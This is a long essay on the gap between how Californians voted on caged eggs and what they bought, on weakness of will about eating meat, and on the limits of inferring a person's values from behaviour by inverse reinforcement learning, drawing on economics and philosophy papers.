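The philosopher Julia Nefsky also doubts that appeals to expected effects can solve the problem. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports her point that these appeals rely either on an extremely small chance of making a difference or on a chance of making only a very tiny one. Someone could accept Norcross's arithmetic and still wonder whether such a remote chance gives them much reason to change what they eat.

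McMullen and Halteman agree that stores keep buffers, but deny that a shopper can infer from this how close she is to a threshold. *Two inadequate arguments against moral vegetarianism* gives the example of a supermarket that sells about 100 steaks a day and stocks 110 to be safe. If sales fall, the store will eventually decide that too many steaks are going unsold and order fewer. The buffer changes with expected sales and doesn't remove the threshold. Richard can print the same number every month because he doesn't mind waste, but McMullen and Halteman argue that animal farming is highly competitive and producers have to respond to demand.

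*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies instead that if the buffers are too large for one shopper to expect any effect, they may also be too large for a group of shoppers to expect one. The objection would then be a reason for the whole group not to bother, and what each of them should do wouldn't conflict with what they should do together.

The replies seem right about shoppers like Maria, who know nothing about their store's orders. She could conclude that her purchase has almost no expected effect only if she knew she was far from a threshold, and the existence of buffers doesn't establish that. But philosophers still disagree. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* describes attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference as unsuccessful or inconclusive at best, and *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy* (2016) concludes that a person's purchases probably make no direct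 difference. *The inefficacy objection and new ethical veganism* (Schwarz 2025) suggests that the replies may better support the view that being vegan is good than that it is obligatory.

Whoever is right, the inefficacy objection can't explain the vote-buy gap by itself, because a single vote almost never decides a statewide ballot. If Maria thinks switching eggs is pointless because one carton changes nothing, she should think the same about voting. But she pays extra for cage-free eggs whether or not her purchase helps a hen, while voting for the ban costs her nothing unless it passes, and then she pays no more than if she had voted against it.

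### One carton or every carton

Even if every purchase has its full effect, someone can have good reason to buy caged eggs and vote to ban them. A hen lays roughly 300 eggs a year, about as many as the average Californian eats, so if Maria switched to cage-free eggs, she would spare about one hen from a cage. Vukina and colleagues found that cage-free eggs cost an average of $1.37 more per dozen, so switching would cost her about $34 a year. Under a ban she would pay about the same, but everyone else would have to switch too, and roughly 30 million hens would be out of cages.

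Economists call this a public good problem. Everyone who cares about hens benefits when hens live better, no matter who pays for it, so each person is tempted to free ride, or let others pay.

Vukina and colleagues built a simple model of the problem. Each shopper buys one carton of eggs, either caged at price *p*₁ or cage-free at price *p*₂. The eggs themselves are worth *u* to her, and *N*₁ other shoppers buy caged eggs. The number λ (lambda) is how much each caged carton bothers her, in dollars, no matter who buys it. Her overall benefit is:

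- *u* − *p*₁ − λ(*N*₁ + 1) if she buys caged eggs
- *u* − *p*₂ − λ*N*₁ if she buys cage-free eggs
- *u* − *p*₂ if a ban makes everyone buy cage-free eggs

In the store, she chooses between the first two. She can't change what the others buy, so λ*N*₁ is the same either way and cancels out. She buys cage-free eggs if

λ ≥ *p*₂ − *p*₁

When she votes, she compares the first with the third. The other shoppers' cartons no longer cancel out, because the ban would replace them too. She supports the ban if λ(*N*₁ + 1) is at least *p*₂ − *p*₁, or in other words if

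λ ≥ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/(1 + *N*₁)

The second threshold is much lower than the first if many people buy caged eggs. Anyone whose λ falls between the two thresholds buys caged eggs but votes to ban them, without any change in her values.

For example, suppose that there are a million shoppers and that cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more. Of these shoppers, 37% don't care about hens at all, so their λ is zero. For the other 63%, λ is spread evenly between zero and $1.80. The share who buy cage-free eggs is then

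63% × (1.80 − 1.37)/1.80 = 15%

The other 850,000 buy caged eggs, so the threshold for supporting the ban is $1.37/850,000, which is less than a thousandth of a cent. Almost everyone who cares about hens at all supports the ban.

| How much a caged carton bothers the shopper | Share of shoppers | Buys | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 37% | Caged | Against the ban |
| Less than $1.37 | 48% | Caged | For the ban |
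| $1.37 or more | 15% | Cage-free | For the ban |

The shares in this example were chosen to match California's results, but the example shows that a large gap between how people vote and what they buy can exist without anyone being confused, hypocritical or weak-willed.

The model can't be exactly right, because it assumes that every additional carton bothers the shopper as much as the first. Someone with a λ of one cent would value the ban at $8,500, because it removes 850,000 caged cartons. Few people who would pay only a cent to spare the hens behind one carton would pay thousands of dollars to spare the rest. But the argument doesn't depend on this assumption. Maria will buy caged eggs and vote to ban them as long as getting all the hens out of cages is worth more to her than the premium, and sparing the hens behind her own carton is worth less.

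Vukina and colleagues compared the model's predictions with votes and egg sales in 18,837 California precincts. The gap between votes and purchases was larger where cage-free eggs cost more relative to caged ones. It was smaller where more voters had registered with right-leaning parties, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the share of people who don't care about hens. They estimated that the gap was about 11 points smaller where right-leaning registration was one standard deviation (19 percentage points) higher. A one-standard-deviation difference in the cage-free price premium went with a change of only about one point.

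This is weak evidence for free riding. Fewer people will buy cage-free eggs where they cost more, which widens the gap whatever people's reasons for supporting the ban. The model also predicts a smaller gap where people differ more in how much they care about hens. Vukina and colleagues claim support for this prediction because an index of education was negatively related to the gap, but the index is higher where residents' education is more alike, so the result goes against the prediction. They also couldn't test whether the gap grows with the number of shoppers, because the whole state voted on one ban.

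### What the ban was worth to voters

Woolley used Proposition 12 to estimate how much people would pay to change living conditions for all hens, not just the hens whose eggs they buy. The idea is that people's votes reflect everything the ban is worth to them, while their purchases reflect only what cage-free eggs are worth to them as shoppers. The difference is the value they place on changing the rest of the market.

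Woolley first used egg sales to estimate how much more people would pay for a dozen eggs because they were cage-free, whether for taste, quality or a clearer conscience. The median across ZIP codes was 11 cents, while the actual premium was about $1.06. (That premium is lower than the $1.37 in Vukina and colleagues' data because Woolley compared large, non-organic eggs.) For a typical buyer of caged eggs, the ban would therefore cost about 95 cents a dozen more than the change was worth to her as a shopper. At about 24 dozen eggs a year, that is roughly $23.

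Woolley then compared 19,061 precincts to see whether support for the ban was lower where this cost was higher. The first comparison showed no sign of this, but a taste for premium food in some neighborhoods could have hidden the effect by raising both the price of cage-free eggs and support for the ban. Woolley therefore used only the part of the price differences that came from the supermarket chains' own policies, measured by the cage-free share of each chain's egg sales elsewhere. In this comparison, support fell as cost rose. Where buyers of caged eggs were evenly split on the ban, an extra dollar a year in cost reduced their support by a little under two percentage points.

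Woolley used this relationship to calculate the yearly cost at which buyers of caged eggs would split evenly on the ban, which was about $17 for the median voter. Woolley had already subtracted what cage-free eggs were worth to this voter as a shopper, so the $17 is what the voter would pay to change how everyone else's eggs were produced. Adding back the subtracted amount, about $2.60 a year, brings the total value of the ban to about $20. The $17 comes to about 70 cents a dozen, more than six times the 11 cents that the typical shopper would pay to make her own carton cage-free.

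The estimate also shows how strong the temptation to free ride is. Californians eat about a billion dozen eggs a year. If a voter would pay $17 to get all the caged ones off the shelves, and each carton counted equally, removing one carton would be worth a few millionths of a cent to her. Concern for the hens would then give her almost no reason to pay a dollar more for a cage-free carton, even if she knew that it would replace a caged one.

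Woolley's figures imply that about 47% of voters who bought caged eggs supported the ban. Woolley assumes that the 30% who bought cage-free or other premium eggs all voted yes, so the remaining 33 points of the 63% yes vote came from the other 70% of voters. With Vukina and colleagues' lower figure for cage-free sales, the same calculation gives about 55%. A large share of people who bought caged eggs therefore wanted to ban them, but it is uncertain whether most did.

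Woolley's model implies that 64% of Californians would benefit on balance from the ban, close to the 63% yes vote. The model was fitted to precinct results from the same vote, so it was bound to come close to the statewide total. The match is therefore not much of an independent check on the model, although Woolley treats it as one.

A more serious problem is expressive voting, in which people may vote to show what they stand for without much thought for what happens if their side wins. One vote is so unlikely to decide the result that a voter can enjoy supporting a good cause at almost no expected cost. Woolley acknowledges that the $17 would then include the value of that satisfaction and overstate what voters would pay for the hens. The estimate also depends on whether voters had the cost in mind. Woolley points out that California's official voter guide, which every registered voter received,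 carried the headline "Consumer Prices Likely to Increase".

If Woolley has correctly isolated the effect of cost, the lower support where the ban cost more is evidence that voters weren't only expressing themselves. But some of the $17 may still reflect the pleasure of voting to help hens.

### An experiment with cookies

Statewide results don't show which individuals voted against their own purchases, but an experiment can. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (2019), Paul, Lusk and colleagues had people shop with real money. Participants could buy a cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive cookie made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted in groups of about five or fifty on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for everyone in the group. If the ban passed, they had to choose again from what was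 left. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk, one of the researchers, describes this procedure in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*

In the basic version of the experiment, about 80% of the people who chose a snack with caged eggs voted to ban such snacks. The researchers varied the experiment to test several explanations.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What happened |
|---|---|---|
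| People who don't buy eggs pass the bans | People who chose caged eggs vote against the ban | About 80% voted for it |
| Shoppers don't know what they are buying | Clear information about the eggs closes the gap | A gap of 15 to 20 points remained |
| A ban helps more animals than one purchase does | The gap is larger in large groups | It was larger in small groups |
| People vote to express themselves | The gap is larger in large groups, where one vote matters less | It was larger in small groups |

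Paul and colleagues found qualified support for the explanation that shoppers lack information, but little for the public good or expressive explanations. Vukina and colleagues report that the experiment also gave some support to a bandwagon effect, in which people conform more as they learn more about what others do. The evidence for all of these explanations is modest, and an earlier thesis on the experiment, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, concluded that the data did not strongly support any of them.

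Mistaken beliefs probably matter more in ordinary stores than they did in the laboratory. Most Americans think the animal products they buy come from humanely treated animals, so some of Proposition 12's supporters may have thought they were banning what other people bought. But the gap that remained when participants had clear information must have another cause.

The results on group size are a problem for Vukina and colleagues' explanation, but perhaps not a large one. If the numbers from the egg example apply to the cookies, and everyone else in the group buys the cheap one, the threshold for supporting a ban is $1.37/5, or about 27 cents, in a group of five and about 3 cents in a group of fifty. The model predicts that 53% of the small group and 62% of the large one will support the ban. A laboratory experiment could easily miss that difference, though chance would also have to explain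 why the result went the other way. A ban on fifty cookies also helps hens hardly more than a ban on five, since either involves only a few eggs. Proposition 12 affected millions of hens, so voters could reasonably have seen it differently.

But this makes the 80% harder to explain as concern for the hens affected. If participants had cared only about how many hens the ban would help, few would probably have given up a cheap cookie to protect almost none. They may have thought it was wrong to sell such food at all, or wanted to make a good impression on the researchers, which would be another case of social desirability bias.

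The small groups also provide some evidence against purely expressive voting. In a group of five, a single vote has a real chance of deciding the result, so participants who voted for the ban risked losing the cookie they had just chosen. However, they risked only a snack, which is a smaller sacrifice than going without eggs for years. Many participants also weren't willing to pay the higher price once the ban was in force. Depending on the version, 22% to 43% of those who had bought a cookie before the ban bought none after it.

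Paul and colleagues found no explanation that accounts for the whole gap, so they consider whether people have different preferences when they shop and when they vote. On this view, people think about themselves when they shop and about the public interest when they vote. The free-riding model is simpler because it applies one set of preferences to both choices, but it doesn't explain the cookie results well. Some people may well think about different things in a store and in a voting booth.

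People seldom mention free riding. For *Why don't people vote like they shop?*, Lusk asked Americans to explain the gap after California's Proposition 2, an earlier anti-cage measure that voters passed in 2008. Of those who gave a usable answer, 59% said that shoppers lacked information, 29% mentioned price, and 17% said that people think differently as citizens and as consumers. Hardly anyone said that a single purchase has little effect while a vote could affect many animals. But respondents were guessing about other people's motives, and people can free ride without thinking of it that way.

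### What Maria's vote and her eggs are evidence of

Maria's purchases and her vote both reveal her preferences, but about different choices. In the store, she decides whether to pay more for her own eggs while everyone else goes on as before, and in the voting booth she decides whether everyone, including her, should have to pay more. She can say no to the first and yes to the second without changing her mind about hens.

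If she knows what she is buying and takes both choices seriously, her purchases imply that sparing one hen from a cage is worth less to her than the premium of $34 a year, and her vote implies that sparing about 30 million is worth more than that. Someone who looked only at her purchases might conclude that she doesn't care about hens, while her vote alone might lead someone to expect her to buy cage-free eggs as soon as a store offered them.

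These limits no longer hold if she was mistaken about the eggs or the cost. If she believed she already bought cage-free eggs, her purchases don't show what she would pay to spare a hen, and she may have voted for the ban because she thought it would cost her nothing. If she voted mainly to side with the hens, she might object when the price of her eggs went up. Telling her which eggs she buys and asking whether she would still want the ban at $34 a year would help separate these possibilities, though her answer would be a stated preference. A vote against repealing the ban, after she had paid the higher price for a few years, would be better evidence.

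## Weakness of will and wanting to eat less meat

Free riding can explain why Maria buys the eggs she votes to ban, but not why she wishes she ate less meat. That wish is about her own meals, and she could act on it without waiting for anyone else. Suppose she thinks she should order the lentil salad at a restaurant but orders a burger, wishing she didn't want it. Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong in such cases, and about whether her order or her wish is the better guide to what she values.

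### Acting against one's own judgment

Akrasia is acting freely against one's own judgment of what it is best to do. Davidson (1970), in *How is Weakness of the Will Possible?*, defines it with three conditions. Applied to Maria, they are:

- She orders the burger intentionally.
- She believes she could order the salad instead.
- She judges that, all things considered, the salad would be better.

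If someone thinks a salad would be better for cows but a burger would be better overall because she has had a hard week, she acts on her judgment by eating the burger and is not akratic.

Davidson found akrasia puzzling because it seems to conflict with two plausible principles. One is that people want an option more if they judge it better. The other is that when people act intentionally, they take the option they want more, provided they believe they are free to take either. Together these principles seem to imply that Maria will order the salad.

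R. M. Hare, the "demi-vegetarian", accepted a conclusion of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), he held that people who don't do what they say they ought to do either can't do it or don't fully hold the judgment. They may just mean that most people would say they ought to. On this view, choices settle what a person's values are. This probably fits some people who say they should eat less meat. But most people who regret ordering a burger could have ordered something else, and it is hard to believe that they are all only reporting other people's opinions.

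Davidson responds by distinguishing two judgments. Maria can judge that the salad comes out better in light of everything she has considered, without concluding outright that it is better. In the same way, a detective can think that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is guilty. Davidson ties action only to the outright conclusion, so Maria can order the burger without contradicting herself. She is still irrational, because a rational person does what she judges best on all the reasons available to her. Maria has a reason to order the burger, since it tastes good, but no reason to let that outweigh the reasons she considers better.

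Many philosophers think this leaves out the clearest cases. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is drinking wine late at night although he has to get up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Maria could say the same about her burger. Alfred Mele's explanation is that a desire can be stronger than the person thinks its object deserves, especially when the reward is close.

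Akrasia doesn't always favor pleasure. In Davidson's example, a man in bed decides that it would be better to stay there than to get up and brush his teeth, but he gets up anyway because his feeling that he ought to brush them is too strong. Maria might similarly judge that it would be best, just this once, to eat her mother's roast, and then find that she can't. Her refusal would be akratic, and an observer who assumed that weakness of will always leads people toward meat would misread it.

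### Breaking a resolution

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks weakness of will is a different failure, that of giving up a resolution too easily. A review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that a resolution combines two intentions: to do something, and not to abandon that plan when tempted to do otherwise. Maria makes a resolution if she decides on Sunday to eat no meat until Friday because she knows she will want a burger on Wednesday.

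| What happens before Maria orders the burger | Akratic | Weak-willed on Holton's account |
|---|---|---|
| She judges the salad better but has never resolved to avoid meat | Yes | No |
| She has resolved to avoid meat and still judges the salad better | Yes | Yes |
| She has resolved to avoid meat, but decides as the waiter arrives that she needs the protein | No | Yes |
| She has resolved to avoid meat, but her doctor has just told her to eat some | No | No |

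Holton originally claimed that his account captured what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will. Mele tested this with a story about Joe, who thinks it would be best to quit smoking but never decides to. May and Holton (2010) report in *What in the world is weakness of will?* that 80% of participants agreed that Joe displayed some weakness of will. But in another version, only 58% rejected the statement that he displayed none. After running their own experiments, May and Holton concluded that the ordinary notion has no strict definition. People are more likely to call someone weak-willed when that person acts against their own judgment, breaks a resolution, or does something immoral. A meat eater who says she lacks willpower could therefore mean several things.

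The third row of the table is probably common. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman 2016) describes Holton's view that temptation often changes people's judgment as well as their behavior. When Maria decides that she needs the protein, she stops being akratic, but only because she has talked herself out of her objection. Dissonance theory can explain why she does this, but on Holton's account she has still failed, because she gave in to the inclination she had resolved to resist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison McIntyre argues that it is usually more rational to break a resolution while admitting that one shouldn't than to invent a reason for breaking it.

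### Wanting not to want a burger

Maria's wish not to want the burger is a second-order desire. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that such desires are central to being a person. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A food critic who has lost her appetite for meat, for example, might want to crave a burger only so that she can describe the craving. But Maria also wants her concern for cows, rather than her appetite, to determine what she orders.

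Frankfurt argued that people identify with a desire when they take its side. If Maria sides with her concern for cows, that concern becomes more fully her own, and her appetite becomes more like an outside force. Frankfurt's example was an addict who takes a drug while hating his craving for it. Another addict might be glad to have the craving, just as another diner might be glad that she loves burgers. If Frankfurt is right, Maria and that diner have different values even though they order the same lunch.

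Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is just another desire. If having an appetite isn't enough to make it represent Maria, having a desire about that appetite isn't enough either. She might also have a third-order desire to stop worrying about what she wants and enjoy her lunch. Frankfurt thought a decisive commitment could end this series, but Watson thought stopping there was arbitrary. He thought a person is represented by her judgments about what is worthwhile.

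There are also more ordinary reasons to doubt that Maria's wish reveals her true self. She may have picked it up from the vegetarians she moved in with last month. It may be so weak that she would take a free pill to remove the craving but wouldn't pay $5 for it. Or she may be deceiving herself, since wishing requires no sacrifice and lets her feel like someone who cares. Second-order desires can also favor eating meat. A squeamish omnivore might wish she cared less about pigs, and a vegetarian might wish she still enjoyed her grandmother's stew.

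Watson's alternative also has a difficulty, because people's actions can show what they care about better than their judgments do. Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he can't do it. Nomy Arpaly and other philosophers deny that a person's judgment of what is best has special authority in cases like this. A farmer's son who believes he ought to kill a pig, and can't, may care about the pig more than his judgment reflects. But the same reasoning applies to someone who accepts an argument for veganism because she can't answer it, and goes on eating cheese, since her judgment that she should be vegan may be the attitude that fits least well with her others.

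Someone may also think hard about meat and endorse eating it. Shahar (2021), in *Why It's OK to Eat Meat*, agrees with many of vegetarians' complaints about the meat industry but argues that an ethical person can still eat ordinary supermarket meat. Lomasky (2014), in *Is It Wrong to Eat Animals?*, thinks that whether people who find meat a guilty pleasure are right to feel guilty depends on how much farming harms the animals and how much eating meat benefits people. If such a defense convinced Maria and she stopped wishing she ate less meat, her wish would have depended on a belief she gave up after thinking about it.

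### Omnivore's akrasia

*The Meat Paradox, Omnivore's Akrasia, and Animal Ethics* (Aaltola, 2019) applies akrasia, or weakness of will, to meat eating. Akratic omnivores, as Aaltola defines them, believe that people shouldn't harm or kill animals for minor reasons and conclude that eating many or all animal products is morally indefensible, but they eat them anyway despite having alternatives. Aaltola distinguishes this from the meat paradox, in which people may act against their affection for animals without acting against their reasoned view. She acknowledges that many meat eaters are not akratic, because they think what they do is right.

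Dissonance theory focuses on the ways people avoid a conflict, such as seeing less mind in a cow or deciding that they need meat. An akratic omnivore may do none of these things. She can know how the cow lived, think that she shouldn't eat it, and eat it without much distress. Discussing someone who takes two helpings of ice cream, the philosopher J. L. Austin observed that people often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

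Aaltola looks to four earlier philosophers for the causes of weakness of will and its remedies. Plato thought it happens because people misjudge how much pleasure and pain an action will bring, and Aristotle thought it happens because they haven't learned to enjoy moderation. She takes from Descartes the idea that people may not actively will the good of others, and from Spinoza the idea that they absorb poorly considered opinions. She recommends that people practice self-control and generosity toward animals, and not rely only on changes to the setting in which they choose.

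Some of these causes would make a person mistaken rather than akratic in Davidson's sense. If Maria underestimates the cow's suffering because her own pleasure is closer, she may judge that eating the burger is better and act on that judgment. Aaltola also mentions the belief that one person's choices make no difference, which is likewise a reason to think that giving up the burger isn't worth it. Her definition of akrasia also differs from Davidson's, since hers is about acting against one's moral judgment and his is about acting against one's judgment of what is best overall. Someone who eats a roast she thinks is morally indefensible, because she thinks keeping the peace with her family matters more, is akratic only on Aaltola's definition.

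### A mistake that may be permissible

In *Morally Permissible Moral Mistakes*, Harman (2016) calls an action a moral mistake if moral reasons make it something one shouldn't do, all things considered. Philosophers usually assume that every moral mistake is wrong, but Harman thinks some are permissible.

Her main example is Amanda, a professor who receives a third draft from a struggling student at 11 p.m. The student will lose his scholarship if he fails the class. Amanda is tired and has no duty to read another draft, but reading this one would take only half an hour, and she concludes that she should. If she went to bed instead, she would make a moral mistake without doing anything wrong.

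Harman suggests that many vegetarians implicitly see eating meat this way. They refuse it for moral reasons, yet they don't criticize friends who order it when they eat together. That would be odd if they thought their friends were doing something seriously wrong, but it makes sense if they think eating meat is a permissible mistake. At the end of the paper, she supposes that it is. In that case, calling it wrong overstates the failing, and saying only that it would be better to abstain understates it.

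The paper argues that permissible mistakes exist, but eating meat may not be one of them. Amanda would only be failing to help her student, while a meat eater pays for something that harms animals. Harman allows that some permissible mistakes are bad to do, such as demanding money back from a friend who would struggle to repay it. But if the harm to animals is serious enough, eating meat is simply wrong.

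Harman's category can explain how a person could sincerely think she shouldn't eat meat and yet have no guilt to suppress, which dissonance theory does not explain. Harman thinks Amanda would be open to criticism, but not blame, if she went to bed. If Maria sees eating her burger the same way, she can be akratic without thinking she has done anything wrong.

*Confessions of a Cheeseburger Ethicist* describes a related position, on which buying a cheeseburger is a mistake because the animals' interests outweigh the buyer's, but spending effort on correcting it would be a greater mistake when there are more important things to do. Someone who holds this view and buys the cheeseburger shows weakness of will in what she eats, but not in how she uses her time. Her lack of effort is evidence of her priorities, but she may still give animals a good deal of weight.

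### How many meat eaters fit the description

Akrasia about meat in general requires judging that one should not eat it, and few people seem to judge this. Only 5% of respondents in *Animal Polling* said that consumers should not eat meat, and some of them presumably don't eat it. Those who said that consumers should buy only from more humane companies are better candidates for akrasia, unless they mistakenly believe that they already do so. The thesis *a meaty problem* concludes that most people who care about animals eat meat with a clear conscience, although it argues that their justifications fail.

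A meat eater can approve of veganism without being akratic. In *We Can't Keep Meating Like This*, Bryant (2019) surveyed about 1,000 British meat eaters and found that nearly three-quarters considered veganism ethical, though most also thought it inconvenient and difficult. They may not think they ought to be vegan, just as people can think it ethical to donate a kidney to a stranger without thinking they ought to do it.

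More people intend to eat less meat than believe that eating it is wrong, and they often fail to act on that intention. But the Dutch cafeteria's regular customers, on average, denied having this problem with vegetarian meals. A minority may still struggle, but this result counts against the idea that most meat eaters do.

Many people who struggle to eat less meat are not motivated by concern for animals. In the 2015 American survey in which two-thirds of adults said they had cut down on some kind of meat, the most common reasons were cost and health. The environment and animal welfare were much less common. Someone who breaks a resolution to eat less beef may be going against her judgment about her health or her budget. If so, her lapse doesn't show how much she cares about cows.

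Vegetarians who lapse are clearer cases, because they have already acted on a resolution. Shahar notes that most vegetarians eventually give up the diet. Buttlar and Pauer cite a study by Asher and Green in which 30% of former vegetarians and vegans, and 16% of current ones, had switched back and forth between eating meat and avoiding it. People who return to the diet probably still see some reason to follow it. Those who left once and never returned may have changed their minds for good reasons, which isn't weakness on either Davidson's or Holton's account.

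Even a current vegetarian who lapses is not necessarily akratic. About half of the vegetarians and vegans whom Rosenfeld and Tomiyama questioned had lapsed, often because of a social occasion. A guest who eats meat because she decides that politeness matters more than avoiding it is acting on her judgment. If she thinks she should refuse but loses her nerve, she is akratic. In either case, she might tell a researcher that she didn't want to be rude.

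None of this gives a reliable percentage, but it suggests that only a minority of meat eaters are akratic about animals.

### Telling akrasia from a mere wish

We could test whether Maria has more than a wish by offering her a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes her for changing her mind later. She might deposit $50 on Sunday and lose it if she eats meat before Friday. If she is content with what she eats, she has no reason to sign up, and if her wish is weak, she probably won't risk the money. If she does sign up, she apparently expects to be tempted and wants to stop herself from giving in. Refusing would show less, because people can think they should stop doing something without ever resolving to stop, as the smoker in Mele's story does.

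The kind of meat she wants to avoid would be some evidence of her motive. If she is worried about her heart or the climate, she has most reason to avoid beef. If she is worried about the number of animals she eats, she should start with chicken. If her reason is cost, she should lose interest in the arrangement when meat gets cheaper.

Regret is useful evidence if nothing unexpected has happened. If Maria judged the salad better when she ordered, she may well regret the burger even though it was as good as she had hoped. If she regrets it only after it makes her ill, or after reading about a slaughterhouse, she is responding to something new. Buttlar and Pauer suggest that people feel more intense regret when they see the issue as a moral one. But regret comes easily once the meal is over and she is no longer hungry, so Maria's regret is more convincing if she orders differently the next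 time.

Repeated attempts are harder to dismiss, because each one takes some effort. If Maria has tried to cut down five times in ten years, while living with different people, she is unlikely to have just picked up the wish from those around her. How she tries matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research suggesting that people who seem good at resisting temptation may have arranged their lives so that they seldom face it. Maria could do this by not keeping ham in the refrigerator. If she keeps buying it and hopes to be strong every evening, she may be just as sincere but worse at controlling herself.

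## Inferring values from behavior when rationality is unknown

Maria buys ham every week and wishes she didn't. Habit, the people around her and weakness of will could each explain how her values lead her to buy it. A system that learns her values by watching her needs an explanation like this before it can infer anything, and it can't determine which one is right from her behavior alone.

### From choices to values

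In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to whatever a system might do, and the system learns to earn the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an application in which Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips from Google Maps to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Recommending routes on this basis improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

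People sometimes choose differently when they face the same choice twice, so researchers often use the Boltzmann model, in which people are more likely to choose better options. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power β × the option's value. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call β the rationality constant. If β is zero, a person chooses at random, and as it grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

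With only two options, the model reduces to a simple equation for the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that she chooses meat:

log-odds of meat = β(value of meat − value of plants)

The equation includes only the difference in value between two dinners, so Maria's choices between them can't show whether she loves both or can barely stand either.

### Nine dinners in ten

Maria eats meat at nine dinners in ten. The odds are 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. If habit or a default also pulls her toward meat, the equation needs another term, *b*, for the strength of that pull:

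2.2 = β(value of meat − value of plants) + *b*

This is one equation with three unknowns, and very different versions of Maria satisfy it.

| β | *b* | Value of meat minus value of plants | What Maria is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 | She prefers meat and mostly eats it |
| 1 | 3 | −0.8 | She prefers plants, but habit pulls her toward meat |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.4 | She strongly prefers meat but chooses carelessly |
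| −1 | 0 | −2.2 | She prefers plants and tends to choose what she likes less |

Every row predicts that Maria will eat meat at nine dinners out of ten. An observer who thought the first two rows equally likely before watching her should therefore still think so afterward, however many dinners he watches.

Maria's shopping agent should buy meat if the first row describes her. In the second row, the pull toward meat is strong enough that someone who valued both meals equally would eat meat at 95% of dinners. Without that pull, Maria would eat meat at only about three dinners in ten, so the agent would serve her better by planning more lentils.

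An agent that assumed *b* = 0 would get no warning that it was wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when people don't choose the way a method assumes, the method still yields a well-defined reward function, but that function may not be theirs. The agent would record a preference for meat of 2.2, and observing more dinners would only make it more confident in that figure.

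### Any values fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem goes far beyond the size of *b*. They describe a person using three things:

- The policy is what she would do in every possible situation.
- The reward function is what she values.
- The planner is whatever turns her values into actions, including her biases and mistakes.

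Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. An observer sees only behavior and has to infer the planner and the reward function from it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume, in the observer's favor, that he knows the whole policy. In Maria's case, he would know what she would order in any restaurant, how she would vote on any ballot and what she would tell any pollster, so there would be no further behavior to observe.

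Even then, he could not work out her values. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it is given. Suppose someone claims that Maria values cows' lives above everything else, and that her planner makes her eat meat at nine dinners in ten, buy caged eggs and vote to ban them no matter what she values. This account predicts everything she does. It would make the same predictions if it claimed instead that she wants cows to suffer.

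Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without a further assumption. Here, the facts are Maria's behavior, and the assumption is about her planner.

They also consider an agent that has to act without knowing the reward function. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns for someone than it could have. They apply a result by Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever the agent does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret any agent could have under any reward function.

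A single dinner shows where the half comes from. Suppose that each dish is worth between −1 and 1 to Maria. The worst mistake is to serve a dish worth −1 when the other is worth 1, for a regret of 2. The agent risks that mistake whether it serves meat or lentils. With these values, if it flips a coin, it gets 0 on average when it could have got 1, so its expected regret is 1 whichever dish she prefers. No plan can guarantee less. But this result covers only the worst case, and it doesn't imply that a sensible guess about Maria's dinner is likely to go badly wrong.

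### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The planner in that proof seems contrived, but countless absurd theories fit any set of measurements, and scientists routinely reject them in favor of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simplicity doesn't work here, because some of the absurd explanations are also among the simplest. They give three, which they call degenerate.

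| Planner | Values | What this means for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the same behavior whatever the values | Everything is worth 0 | She has no preferences at all and just does what she does |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate value | Whatever she does is worth 1, and anything else 0 | She wants exactly what she does: meat on nine evenings, lentils on the tenth, caged eggs, and a vote to ban them |
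| Picks the action with the lowest immediate value | Whatever she does is worth −1, and anything else 0 | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

The second takes revealed preference to its extreme. It treats every lapse as a success, and even her complaint that she eats too much meat as just another thing she wanted to say.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. The argument has three steps:

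1. Any planner and reward function that fit Maria can be turned into her policy by running one on the other. So no pair that fits her can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each degenerate pair consists of her policy plus a line or two of code.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits her can be.

Even if the shortest description of Maria's behavior starts from her real values, that doesn't help identify them. A degenerate pair can use the same description to generate the behavior and then discard the values. This adds only a few lines.

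Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable account of a person is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. For Maria, it would have to specify how much of her meat eating is habit, how far she believes what she says about protein, and which of her dinners are lapses, though we need none of this to predict what she eats. They offer this claim as a conjecture and support it with examples. In anchoring, for instance, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, affects how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

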